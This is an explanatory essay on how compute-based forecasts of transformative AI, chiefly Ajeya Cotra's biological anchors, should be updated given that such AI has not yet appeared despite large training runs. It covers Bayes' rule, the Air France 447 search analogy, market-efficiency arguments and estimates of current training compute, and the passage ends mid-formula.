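# Updating Forecasts of the Compute Needed for Transformative AI Against the Compute Already Available

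## Forecasting from required compute, and the problem of amounts already available

Compute-based forecasting estimates when a particular kind of artificial intelligence will arrive by comparing the computation needed to create it with the computation developers can afford. Nobody knows how much is needed, so forecasters use a probability distribution, and its low end often covers amounts that companies have already used. The AI does not exist, which is evidence against those amounts, and forecasters have to decide how much to reduce their probability.

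### Training compute and transformative AI

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameters, then train the network by feeding it examples and repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters so that its answers improve. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this training as a massive amount of trial and error. Training costs money because every trial requires computation.

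Training compute is the total arithmetic done to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, with 1e23 meaning a 1 followed by 23 zeros. A thousand chips, each performing 1e15 FLOP per second, would take about 28 hours to perform 1e23 FLOP. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP are four OOMs apart.

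Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known compute-based forecast while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it more concretely in an interview with Daniel Filan as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Because this definition doesn't specify the AI's design, Cotra bases her calculations on a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about such growth if people ran copies of it everywhere. She uses the date when someone could afford to train that model as a proxy for when TAI arrives. TAI might arrive earlier than this if a collection of specialised systems transforms the economy first, or later if training data is scarce even when enough compute is available.

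### Comparing a requirement with a budget

The forecast combines a probability distribution over the smallest amount of training compute that would produce TAI, called the requirement distribution, with a projection of the compute a developer could buy for one training run in each future year. The projected compute is the money someone would spend on the run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below that year's projected compute. If the projection reaches 1e30 FLOP in some year, and 20% of the distribution lies below 1e30, the forecast for that year is 20%.

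Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, which has the same effect as a bigger budget. A summary of Cotra's work by the research group Epoch AI lists the rates she assumed from 2025 on: spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three. Over a decade those rates multiply to about 32 × 16 × 16, or roughly 8,000, so the budget gains nearly four OOMs on the requirement. Cotra's median date was around 2050. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put the actual growth in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, at 10.7 times a year, compared with forecasts of about 3.6 from Cotra's model and a successor, and attributed most of the gap to algorithms. As a result, the budget has passed through the low end of the requirement distribution much sooner than Cotra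 projected.

The compute required is harder to estimate than the compute available. In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others reasoned that human-level AI would come when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which they expected between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts underestimated how much it takes to find the right program, without which such a computer is of little use. Developers search for that program through training.

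*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) offers six guesses at the size of that search, called anchor hypotheses, each tying the required compute to a biological quantity. Two of them count computation directly. A human brain performs perhaps 1e15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about 1e9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which gives 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime. For evolution, Cotra multiplies the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by about 1e25 FLOP per second, the combined rate of all animals alive at a given time, and gets 1e41 FLOP.

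The other four start from the size of the model and use a formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person would in one second. Cotra's central value is 1e16, ten times her estimate for the brain. *H*, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The last term is the number of such stretches needed to train a model with *P* parameters, with *K* and α fitted to existing systems. Most of the disagreement is about *H*. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, whereas learning to run a research programme might give it after a year. Increasing *H* from half a minute to a year multiplies the total by a million, which accounts for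 most of the difference between the short-horizon and long-horizon rows below.

| Anchor hypothesis | What sets the amount | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 1e27 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
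| Medium-horizon neural network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The lifetime figure is from before Cotra adjusted for the amounts of compute that were affordable. After the adjustment, it was about 1e28.

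Two conditions apply to every number in the table. First, the requirement assumes the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Later algorithms shift the whole distribution down, and Cotra notes that it may come to include amounts below any she considered possible for 2020. Second, the requirement allows researchers roughly two to five years of trying. A requirement of 1e25 FLOP therefore means that a field with that much compute, and a few years to work out how to use it, would produce TAI, not that the first run of that size would. If 1e25 FLOP became affordable only last month, the absence of TAI today is weak evidence against that requirement.

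### The low end

The lifetime hypothesis is where the trouble is plainest. Its anchor is 1e24 FLOP. In 2019 the company DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 1e23 FLOP, one OOM less, at a cost that Cotra puts at around $1 million. (AlphaStar is a convenient marker and not a record-breaker by much: according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems had already passed 1e23 in 2017.)

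Cotra does not believe 1e24 would be enough. She places the median three OOMs above the anchor, partly because current systems learn much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of play, yet neither was transformative. She also cites a comparison that found human technologies cost three to five OOMs more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. But she spreads the probability widely around the new median, and a substantial part of it is still below 1e23. Taken at face value, the lifetime hypothesis implied a real chance that a company could have trained TAI in 2019 with less compute than DeepMind had just used to train AlphaStar.

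Developers have since used much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, which is half the lifetime median before adjusting for better algorithms. A FLOP achieves more with today's methods than with those of 2020. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Present capacity is the amount that developers have used or could buy for one run today, measured in the same units as the requirement distribution.

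The estimates at the other end of the table don't have this problem. Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model somewhat larger than the brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Nobody has tried it, so the absence of TAI is not evidence about whether it would work.

### Bayes' rule for something that has not happened

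Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Let *P*(*r*) be the probability that a forecaster gives to a requirement of *r* FLOP before taking into account that TAI is absent. Let *L*(*r*) be the likelihood of non-arrival: the probability that TAI would still be absent today if *r* were the true requirement. Then

$$P(r \mid \text{no TAI}) = \frac{P(r)\,L(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\,L(r')}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times *L*, the likelihood that TAI would not have arrived yet. Renormalising, or dividing by the sum, makes the probabilities add up to one again. *L* is 1 for any requirement above the most compute developers have ever been able to buy, since TAI would certainly be absent. For lower requirements, *L* is between 0 and 1.

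To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose present capacity is 1e26 FLOP. If the requirement were under 1e24, TAI would almost certainly exist by now, so *L* is 0.05. If it were between 1e24 and 1e26, enough compute would have become available more recently, so the case that TAI would already exist is weaker and *L* is 0.4.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Before | *L* | Before × *L* | After | After truncation at 1e26 |
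|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e24 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1e24 to 1e26 | 15% | 0.4 | 0.060 | 7.4% | 0% |
| 1e26 to 1e30 | 30% | 1 | 0.300 | 36.8% | 40% |
| Above 1e30 | 45% | 1 | 0.450 | 55.2% | 60% |

The last column shows truncation, in which the forecaster sets the probability below a threshold to zero and renormalises the rest. This is Bayes' rule with *L* equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so truncation is correct when TAI would certainly have appeared already if the requirement were below the threshold.

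In both "after" columns, the two bottom rows, for requirements above 1e26, keep their old ratio of two to three. The fact that TAI has not arrived shifts probability away from requirements below 1e26, but it doesn't change the relative probability of 1e28 and 1e38. The columns differ in the 8% that the graded update leaves below 1e26. That 8% is the probability of an overhang, in which enough compute for TAI is already available but nobody has yet found the right way to use it. Truncation rules out an overhang permanently, because updating multiplies the existing probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Cotra's adjustment combines the two methods, with a cut at the bottom and a gradual reduction above it.

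### An unsuccessful search

People who search for lost ships and aircraft use the same rule. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find the wreck, and the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where it might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's method. The analysts scattered 75,000 points over the map, each a possible location of the wreck. They multiplied each point's weight by the probability that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to sum to one.

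One of those searches had used two ships to listen for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. The analysts gave the sensors a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and records of earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. Allowing for two beacons that might well have survived or failed together, they put the overall probability of detection at 0.77, so hearing nothing left every point within range of the ships' tracks with 0.23 of its weight. If a region had held 40% of the probability and the ships had covered all of it and nothing else, it would have dropped to about 13%, which is still too much to rule the region out.

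They had less faith in the aerial and surface search of the first days, which went almost six days without sighting any debris. They put a probability of 0.7 on that search having been ineffective for reasons unknown to them, so it could reduce the weight of any point on the map by at most 30%, however thoroughly the aircraft seemed to have covered the spot.

Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of renewed searching, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators tested a recovered beacon and found that it gave no signal even on a full battery. The estimate of 0.77 had therefore been too high. The analysts had partly suspected this and had drawn a second map on the assumption that both beacons were dead, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*,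 points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed it could not be in an area already searched.

Stone and colleagues did truncate in one place. The aircraft's last position report and the end of its messages were less than four minutes apart, and the investigators concluded that it could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles in between. The analysts therefore set the probability outside a 40-mile circle to zero and renormalised. The zero was justified because an airliner's top speed limits how far it can fly, whereas hearing nothing through a microphone does not rule out wreckage nearby.

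The comparison with compute is imperfect. Ships search a seabed patch by patch, but a developer with 1e25 FLOP has enough for every smaller requirement too, so the searched region is everything below a limit that rises each year. A more serious difference is that Stone and colleagues could base their detection probability on the physics of sound in water and on beacons recovered from earlier crashes, whereas there are no earlier cases of TAI. The likelihood of non-arrival has to come from an argument about what companies would have done with the compute they had. In its simplest form, the argument is that if a few million dollars' worth had been enough, one of them would have built TAI by now.

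## Would transformative AI already exist if it were cheap?

Cotra used this argument against her own lifetime hypothesis. The hypothesis implied a large probability that somebody could train a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. In 2020 many companies could have spent that much, and none of them had such a model. She called this a major point against the hypothesis. How much it should lower the probability of a cheap requirement depends on how likely it is that someone would already have built a transformative model if it were affordable.

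### The argument from efficient markets

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information. Cotra writes that the lifetime hypothesis contradicts market efficiency, because it implies that AI companies and the inputs to AI research are radically mispriced. If $100 million of computation could make the world economy grow ten times faster, investors should have bid up the price of chips, researchers and AI companies long before 2020.

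Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Many firms could have paid for the training run.
2. The profit would have been large enough that at least one of them wanted to.
3. They knew how to do it, or would have found out by trying.
4. The rest of the world would have noticed the result by now.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four premises a probability of 90%, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that TAI would already exist is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That makes *L*, the likelihood of non-arrival, 0.34, so the forecaster should multiply the probability of that requirement by about a third before renormalising. An *L* of 0.05 would require nearly 99% confidence in every premise, and truncation, which sets *L* to 0, would require certainty in all of them.

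The largest technology companies could almost certainly have afforded a project like AlphaStar. Including experiments and salaries, a whole project cost perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, or between $10 million and $100 million for one like AlphaStar. Each of these companies held about $100 billion in cash, a thousand times the top of that range.

Whether they would have wanted to pay depends on the price and on how likely they thought success was. For a firm that expects to keep $1 trillion in profit if it builds TAI, a $1 million run is worth the gamble if the chance of success is at least one in a million. A $1 billion run needs a chance of at least one in a thousand, and a $30 billion run needs at least 3%. Almost any executive who took the idea seriously would accept the odds on the $1 million run, but in 2020 few would have accepted them on the $30 billion run.

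Cotra likewise told Filan that if TAI cost a million dollars, it would very probably have happened already, whereas at $30 billion she was indifferent. Her update therefore weakens gradually between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. She also listed reasons why firms might spend less than the sums above suggest: people are risk-averse with so much money, lenders set limits, and much of the benefit might go to society instead of the firm that paid. Filan added that a firm might hold back if it thought TAI could cause a catastrophe, but Cotra didn't expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

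The weakest premise is that firms would have known how to build TAI. An efficient market reflects the information people have, so if nobody had any reason to think TAI was cheap, the low prices of 2020 would have been efficient. The argument requires that the information was available, or that firms could have got it cheaply by experimenting.

The absence of TAI is much stronger evidence against a fairly small model that learns from frequent feedback than against a very large model that learns from little data, although both might need the same number of FLOP. Cotra describes these as two ways the lifetime hypothesis might turn out true. The small model would run on perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and learn a transformative task from feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. Companies were already training similar models, so they could have come across a transformative one while trying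 to build something else. The large model would have to learn from far less data than any existing method allows, and Cotra knew of no plausible way to achieve that quickly.

### The missing intermediate stages

Cotra's second argument is that technologies usually improve gradually, with modest versions in use before the powerful ones. Under the lifetime hypothesis, the annual economic value added by machine learning would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, and world growth would go from about 3% to about 30% without passing through the levels in between. Cotra thought that if TAI had been so close in 2020, AI would have been adding far more value than it was, though she doesn't claim that markets are always efficient or that progress is always continuous.

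The two arguments support each other. A company that earns billions from one model has an obvious reason to try a run ten times larger, so firms would learn from useful intermediate models that TAI was within reach. But both arguments can fail if the crucial ability appears suddenly at some scale, because firms would then have no profitable earlier models to learn from.

It is hard to say which forerunners a forecaster should have expected. Self-driving cars were not ready by 2020, although companies had spent far more on them than DeepMind spent on AlphaStar. This was a poor test of what large networks could do, because much of the money probably went to things other than training, and the networks in the cars were probably at least a hundred times smaller than GPT-3.

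Cotra wrote elsewhere in the same report that techniques very similar to those of 2020 could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples included customer service, research assistance and repetitive factory work. Code-completion tools, by contrast, were so far only "a little bit useful". If she was right, companies had passed up a lot of value because they lacked time, data or interest. That makes it less surprising that they would also have missed TAI, even though it would have been worth much more.

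The continuity argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2020, when neither TAI nor its forerunners existed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by 2026, AI systems could often complete very large software-engineering jobs if the results were easy to check. A forecaster can still say that such systems didn't exist when 1e23 FLOP was a large run. But they do exist at the amounts of compute developers have used most recently, so continuity gives little reason to think that TAI must require much more.

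### Affordable and attempted

The market argument fails if there is an overhang, which means that developers could build TAI but don't because "no-one's realised it's possible". The machine-learning researcher Andy Jones gave this explanation in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020) and feared that there was an overhang at the time. He thought developers could build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any that existed, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

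If Jones was right about what those companies could do, they had been able to afford much larger runs for some time and had not tried them. Firms' spending depends on their beliefs, and Cotra told Filan that her projection of spending is conditional on firms believing they have a good shot at some extraordinary AI system. The projection is therefore reasonable for estimating when TAI will become affordable. But a forecaster who also uses it to decide which compute requirements the world has already tested will overstate how many have been, because it includes money that firms would have spent only if they had held that belief, which they did not.

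Even a completed training run tests only the task the model was trained on. AlphaStar could not have learned to run a research programme by playing StarCraft, however much it played, so its training shows little about what the same compute could have achieved with other data. GPT-3 was a better test because it learned from text on nearly every subject.

Cotra gives a smaller example in which researchers had at least been trying. Suppose that the ability to pick up a new video game in a few minutes, as people do, required only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. Suppose also that the model runs on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and needs one hour-long example for each parameter. The training would take

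$$10^{11} \times 3600 \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} = 2.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

which she priced at $2.25 million. Researchers had made various attempts at models that learn that fast, without success, and she took this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. She also considered a conventional network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. Training that on the same problem would have cost about $200 million, far more than anyone was spending on a run, so the lack of such a model was no evidence against the conventional approach.

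The number of firms matters less if their decisions are correlated. If 20 firms each had an independent 10% chance of making a serious attempt, the chance that at least one did so would be 88%. If all 20 read the same papers and share the same doubts, that chance could be close to 10%. The same question of independence arose with Flight 447's two beacons. Some critics of compute-based forecasting also think that TAI depends on conceptual work about the nature of intelligence, which they believe has grown much more slowly than spending on chips because so many new researchers pursue similar ideas.

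Since 2020, several companies have trained models on very broad data with far more than 1e23 FLOP. For amounts of compute well below the largest of these runs, forecasters can now look at what the models can do instead of imagining what a profit-seeking firm would have done. They still need the market argument for amounts between the largest run anyone has done and the largest someone could have bought.

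### Data and environments

Cotra's compute estimates assume that developers have suitable data and environments (simulated settings where a model can act and get feedback). Without them, developers can't build TAI however little compute it requires, so its absence is not evidence about the compute requirement.

Readers debated how likely this is in the comments under Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. One thought GPT-3 was a lucky case, because text is plentiful and predicting the next word gives developers an obvious way to use more compute, while nobody knows what data would teach a model the skills of a transformative system. Another replied that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build environments and collect examples. The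 first reader answered that this works for things like translated documents and annotated video, but that these examples come to mind because they are the easy ones.

Even the optimistic reply includes a five-year delay. It also shows how misleading the price of compute can be when the requirement is low. A tenth of AlphaStar's $1 million would have paid one such professional for a year. If TAI needed only 1e23 FLOP but also $1 billion of specially made data, it would have looked extremely cheap to anyone who counted only the compute, but firms would still have needed a strong reason to pay for it.

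Cotra allows for this problem when she turns compute into dates. In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she expects her model to overestimate the probability of TAI in the very short term, around 2025, because datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance may delay it even when the compute is affordable. She writes that a few years is not much time to build key infrastructure.

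This is in tension with her update. If missing data would probably have delayed TAI even with enough compute, the absence of TAI is less surprising and is weaker evidence about how much compute it needs. A forecaster counts part of the same evidence twice if they lower the near-term probability because of such bottlenecks, then lower it again because TAI hasn't appeared, as though there had been no bottlenecks. Including the chance of a bottleneck in *L* avoids this.

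### Lags and unreleased models

A compute requirement concerns when somebody can train a transformative model, but the public would see the model's effects on the economy later. After training, a company has to test the model, adapt it to particular jobs and persuade customers to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve its use. Even if the company released the model immediately, its effects could take a year or more to appear in growth statistics, although the press and the stock market would react sooner.

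Existing models may also be more capable than their everyday use suggests. Their capability depends heavily on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, breaks up its work and checks the results. Redwood Research expects fairly straightforward improvements in scaffolding to make models significantly more useful than the versions in widespread public use. And companies keep some models internal, either permanently or during the months of testing before a release.

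None of this is a reason to put much probability on a very low requirement. Developers have been using 1e23 FLOP since 2017, so a two-year lag makes no difference there. The lag matters a great deal for the most recent amounts. Astral Codex Ten has effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, which is a factor of about 114 over two years. Developers have therefore had access to the top two OOMs of their current compute for less time than success might take to become visible, and *L* there should be close to 1.

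### The overhang objection

A commenter on the forum LessWrong rejected the inference altogether, calling the discount fallacious and summing it up as "if it were that easy, it'd be here already". The commenter argued that if an estimate shows a modest amount of compute would be enough with the right algorithm, and developers already use more than that without success, then current algorithms must be poor and have a lot of room to improve. On this view, a better algorithm could bring very large gains on existing hardware.

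The commenter also asked why algorithms so far from the best possible wouldn't keep holding up progress, and answered that developers can make up for bad algorithms with an enormous amount of compute until they have an AI just good enough to help with research. That AI then speeds up the search for better algorithms, and training costs fall rapidly.

Another commenter replied that Cotra had not discounted her estimate of the brain's computation. She had adjusted the step from that estimate to the compute needed to train TAI with current algorithms, because current algorithms seem to be worse than the brain's. Both sides agree on this point, but they disagree about how quickly algorithms will improve.

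Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the claim that 2020 algorithms need more than a given amount of compute to produce transformative AI from the claim that no algorithm could do so with less. The table works through an invented example for 1e23 FLOP.

| What is true | Before | *L* | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithms of 2020 can produce TAI with 1e23 FLOP | 10% | 0.1 | 1% |
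| They can't, but some undiscovered algorithm could | 50% | 0.95 | 54% |
| No algorithm could | 40% | 1 | 45% |

*L* is 0.95 in the middle row because somebody might have discovered the algorithm by now, but probably wouldn't have. The absence of TAI almost eliminates the possibility that the methods of 2020 were good enough. But the probability that some algorithm could produce TAI with 1e23 FLOP, which is the sum of the top two rows, drops only from 60% to 55%.

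Cotra's update concerns the algorithms of 2020, where the evidence is strong. A forecaster would be wrong to apply the same cut to the methods of 2030. Filan asked whether they should tell developmental psychologists that the update refutes the view of the newborn mind as a blank slate. Cotra said that simple large networks do seem to learn much less efficiently than the brain, which counts against some versions of that view. But this evidence covers only simple networks, and better learning methods may exist.

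We can't infer how much better algorithms could be from the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk who rejected Cotra's whole approach, thinks the software of the human brain is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he wouldn't bet on AI in the coming decades being well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. These views are compatible, because such efficient algorithms could be possible even if nobody finds them in the coming decades.

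The record since 2020 favours the commenter's diagnosis. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithmic efficiency in frontier AI improved by about 200% a year, against the 30% in Cotra's model. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of about a 4-fold one, so the algorithms of 2020 had a lot of room to improve. Cotra also told Filan she had assumed that the hypotheses under which TAI is already cheap have less room for improvement than the others, whereas someone who believes in an overhang would assume the opposite.

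Finding a better algorithm may not take much compute either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists innovations used in prominent open models, including Llama 3, and estimates the compute used to develop them. FlashAttention, a faster way to perform a central operation in language models, took about 6e20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train AlphaStar. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible amount. These two mostly help developers use their chips more efficiently and do little to reduce the FLOP a model needs, so they are only a loose guide to the kind of discovery that would end an overhang.

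If such discoveries require few resources, an overhang could end without warning, in a small laboratory as easily as a large one. But thousands of people would also have had the resources to look, and they haven't yet found an algorithm that produces TAI. That is some evidence against an easy discovery, but not against a difficult one.

### Doubts about the whole argument

People who expected TAI within about five years told Cotra that she thinks markets are too efficient. She admitted to Filan that she was more or less ruling out their view in advance, though not absolutely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a more general criticism of her draft. He thought the update should be fairly small, because it rests on armchair speculation about what markets and AI capabilities should look like in the years before TAI. Perhaps the market isn't efficient, he wrote, and perhaps there really is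 an overhang. (He also wanted a matching reduction at the high end.)

There is a simple way to include this doubt. Let *w* be the probability that the reasoning about markets is so mistaken that non-arrival carries no information, and let *L*₀ be the likelihood if the reasoning is sound. Then

$$L = w + (1-w)L_0$$

The Flight 447 analysts allowed in the same way for the possibility that the aerial search had been ineffective. Suppose there is a 10% probability, before the update, that the requirement is below some level, and that *L*₀ is 0.05.

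| Chance that the reasoning is worthless (*w*) | *L* | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 3.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 7.4% |

More premises about what firms would do can't push *L* below *w*. To get a lower figure, a forecaster needs evidence that doesn't depend on a theory of markets, such as the results of training runs. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore strongest for amounts of compute that firms could have bought but didn't, which in 2020 meant nearly everything priced between $10 million and $30 billion. It is weaker for amounts that many developers have since used to train general-purpose models, because the evidence there comes from the training runs themselves.

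### Choosing a likelihood

To choose *L* for a particular compute requirement, a forecaster can suppose that the requirement is correct and ask what should have happened since that much compute became affordable. The table does this with invented probabilities for two amounts of compute, one that several developers have used for most of a decade and one that a few have been able to buy for about a year. Each probability is conditional on the answers above it being yes.

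| Question | Used for most of a decade | Affordable for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone used this much in a serious attempt at a broadly capable system? | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Did they have the data and environments they needed? | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Have they had enough time to find a method that works? | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Would outsiders know by now? | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Probability that TAI would be known to exist | 0.75 | 0.12 |
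| *L*₀ | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| *L*, with a 20% chance that the reasoning is worthless | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The definition of the requirement partly answers the question about time, because it allows researchers two to five years of trying. Once a field has worked seriously with an amount of compute for longer than that, with the right data, the probability should be close to 1. A forecaster who still gives a much lower figure probably believes that TAI needs an idea that would take longer to find. In that case, the requirement with today's algorithms is higher than the amount in question, and the belief belongs in the estimate of algorithmic progress instead.

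## Stating present capacity in the forecast's own units

To fill in a table like that one, a forecaster has to know how much compute developers have now and how much they had a few years ago. Cotra's comparison was easy in one respect, because she compared 2020 training runs with the compute required using 2020 algorithms. Anyone who repeats her update in 2026 has to decide which current training runs to count, then estimate how much compute the same results would have taken with 2020 algorithms.

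### Which run to count

The obvious measure of present capacity is the compute used in the largest training run that anyone has completed. It requires no guesses about how firms would have spent their money, and researchers have seen the run's results. But it may be well below the compute a firm could use if it had a strong reason to try.

Compute-based forecasts project the largest run a firm could buy, so using today's value keeps the update consistent with the rest of the model. The evidence doesn't bear on requirements above this value, since *L* is 1 for all of them. The weakness of this measure is that it counts runs firms could buy but haven't, and a run that hasn't happened provides no evidence about whether its compute is enough.

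A stricter choice is the largest amount of compute that developers have been using for several years. Cotra's requirement allows a field two to five years to learn how to use its compute, and developers haven't had that long with more recent amounts. But this figure is always out of date. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which amounts to about 125-fold growth over three years.

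In late 2026 the definitions give figures almost two OOMs apart:

| Definition | Physical FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In use for about three years | 5e25 | Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 |
| Largest known completed run | 5e26 | xAI's Grok 4 |
| Affordable for one run | about 4e27 | Nine months of the largest data centre of late 2025 |

The last row is calculated from several estimates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' top speed, that is roughly 2e25 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre of the time could do over 20 such runs a month, or 4e26 FLOP, and expected the Colossus 2 site to more than double that by the end of 2026.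 Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. Nine months at 4e26 FLOP a month is 3.6e27 FLOP, or over 7e27 if Colossus 2 grew as Lee expected.

Whether a firm "could" do this depends on what it would give up. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which would be "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A narrower measure of capacity counts only the compute already used for training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the total for all the notable models of 2023 at 1.35e26 FLOP, including 5e25 for Gemini Ultra. A single run using all of that compute would have been less than three times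 the size of Gemini Ultra's.

A forecaster who wants a single cut-off should use the top row, because truncation requires near certainty and only the amounts in that row have been adequately tested. For a gradual reduction, both the top and bottom rows are useful, because the evidence is strong below 5e25 and there is none above the affordable figure.

### How well anyone knows the largest run

Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, about a year after its release. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by then. Such a run may have happened without being listed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that its database includes only publicly known models and adds them some time after training. Anthropic alone had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November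 2026, on charts it published that December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* put two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos and one called Spud, at about 1e27 FLOP. It assumed that a company would devote 300 megawatts of chips to a run, enough for 4e20 operations per second. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3e27 operations. These are 8-bit operations, though, and Lee counted 16-bit ones. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the choice of precision alone can double a FLOP figure.

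Evidence also suggests that runs are smaller than outsiders assume. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Because he said "most", a Mythos run of 1e27 is still possible, but his statement does mean that a model's quality is a poor guide to its compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 likewise used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Planned runs also can't be counted as completed ones, since they may be delayed. In August 2026, OpenAI had its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

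After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI does not divide its compute total for Grok 4 between the two stages. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. If the two stages used equal amounts of compute, leaving out reinforcement learning would halve the compute total, a shift of 0.3 OOMs. A requirement for TAI covers all the training a system needs, so a forecaster should include both stages where possible.

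When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. This method overstates the FLOP used by a developer with unusually good algorithms. Multiplying such an estimate by the gain in algorithmic efficiency would count part of the gain twice.

An estimate of 5e26 FLOP for the largest completed run, give or take half an order of magnitude, seems reasonable. Converting it to 2020 terms adds much more uncertainty than that.

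### Converting to 2020 terms

Cotra states her requirement for 2020 algorithms, so present capacity has to be in effective compute with 2020 as the base year:

$$C_{2020} = C \times g^{\,n}$$

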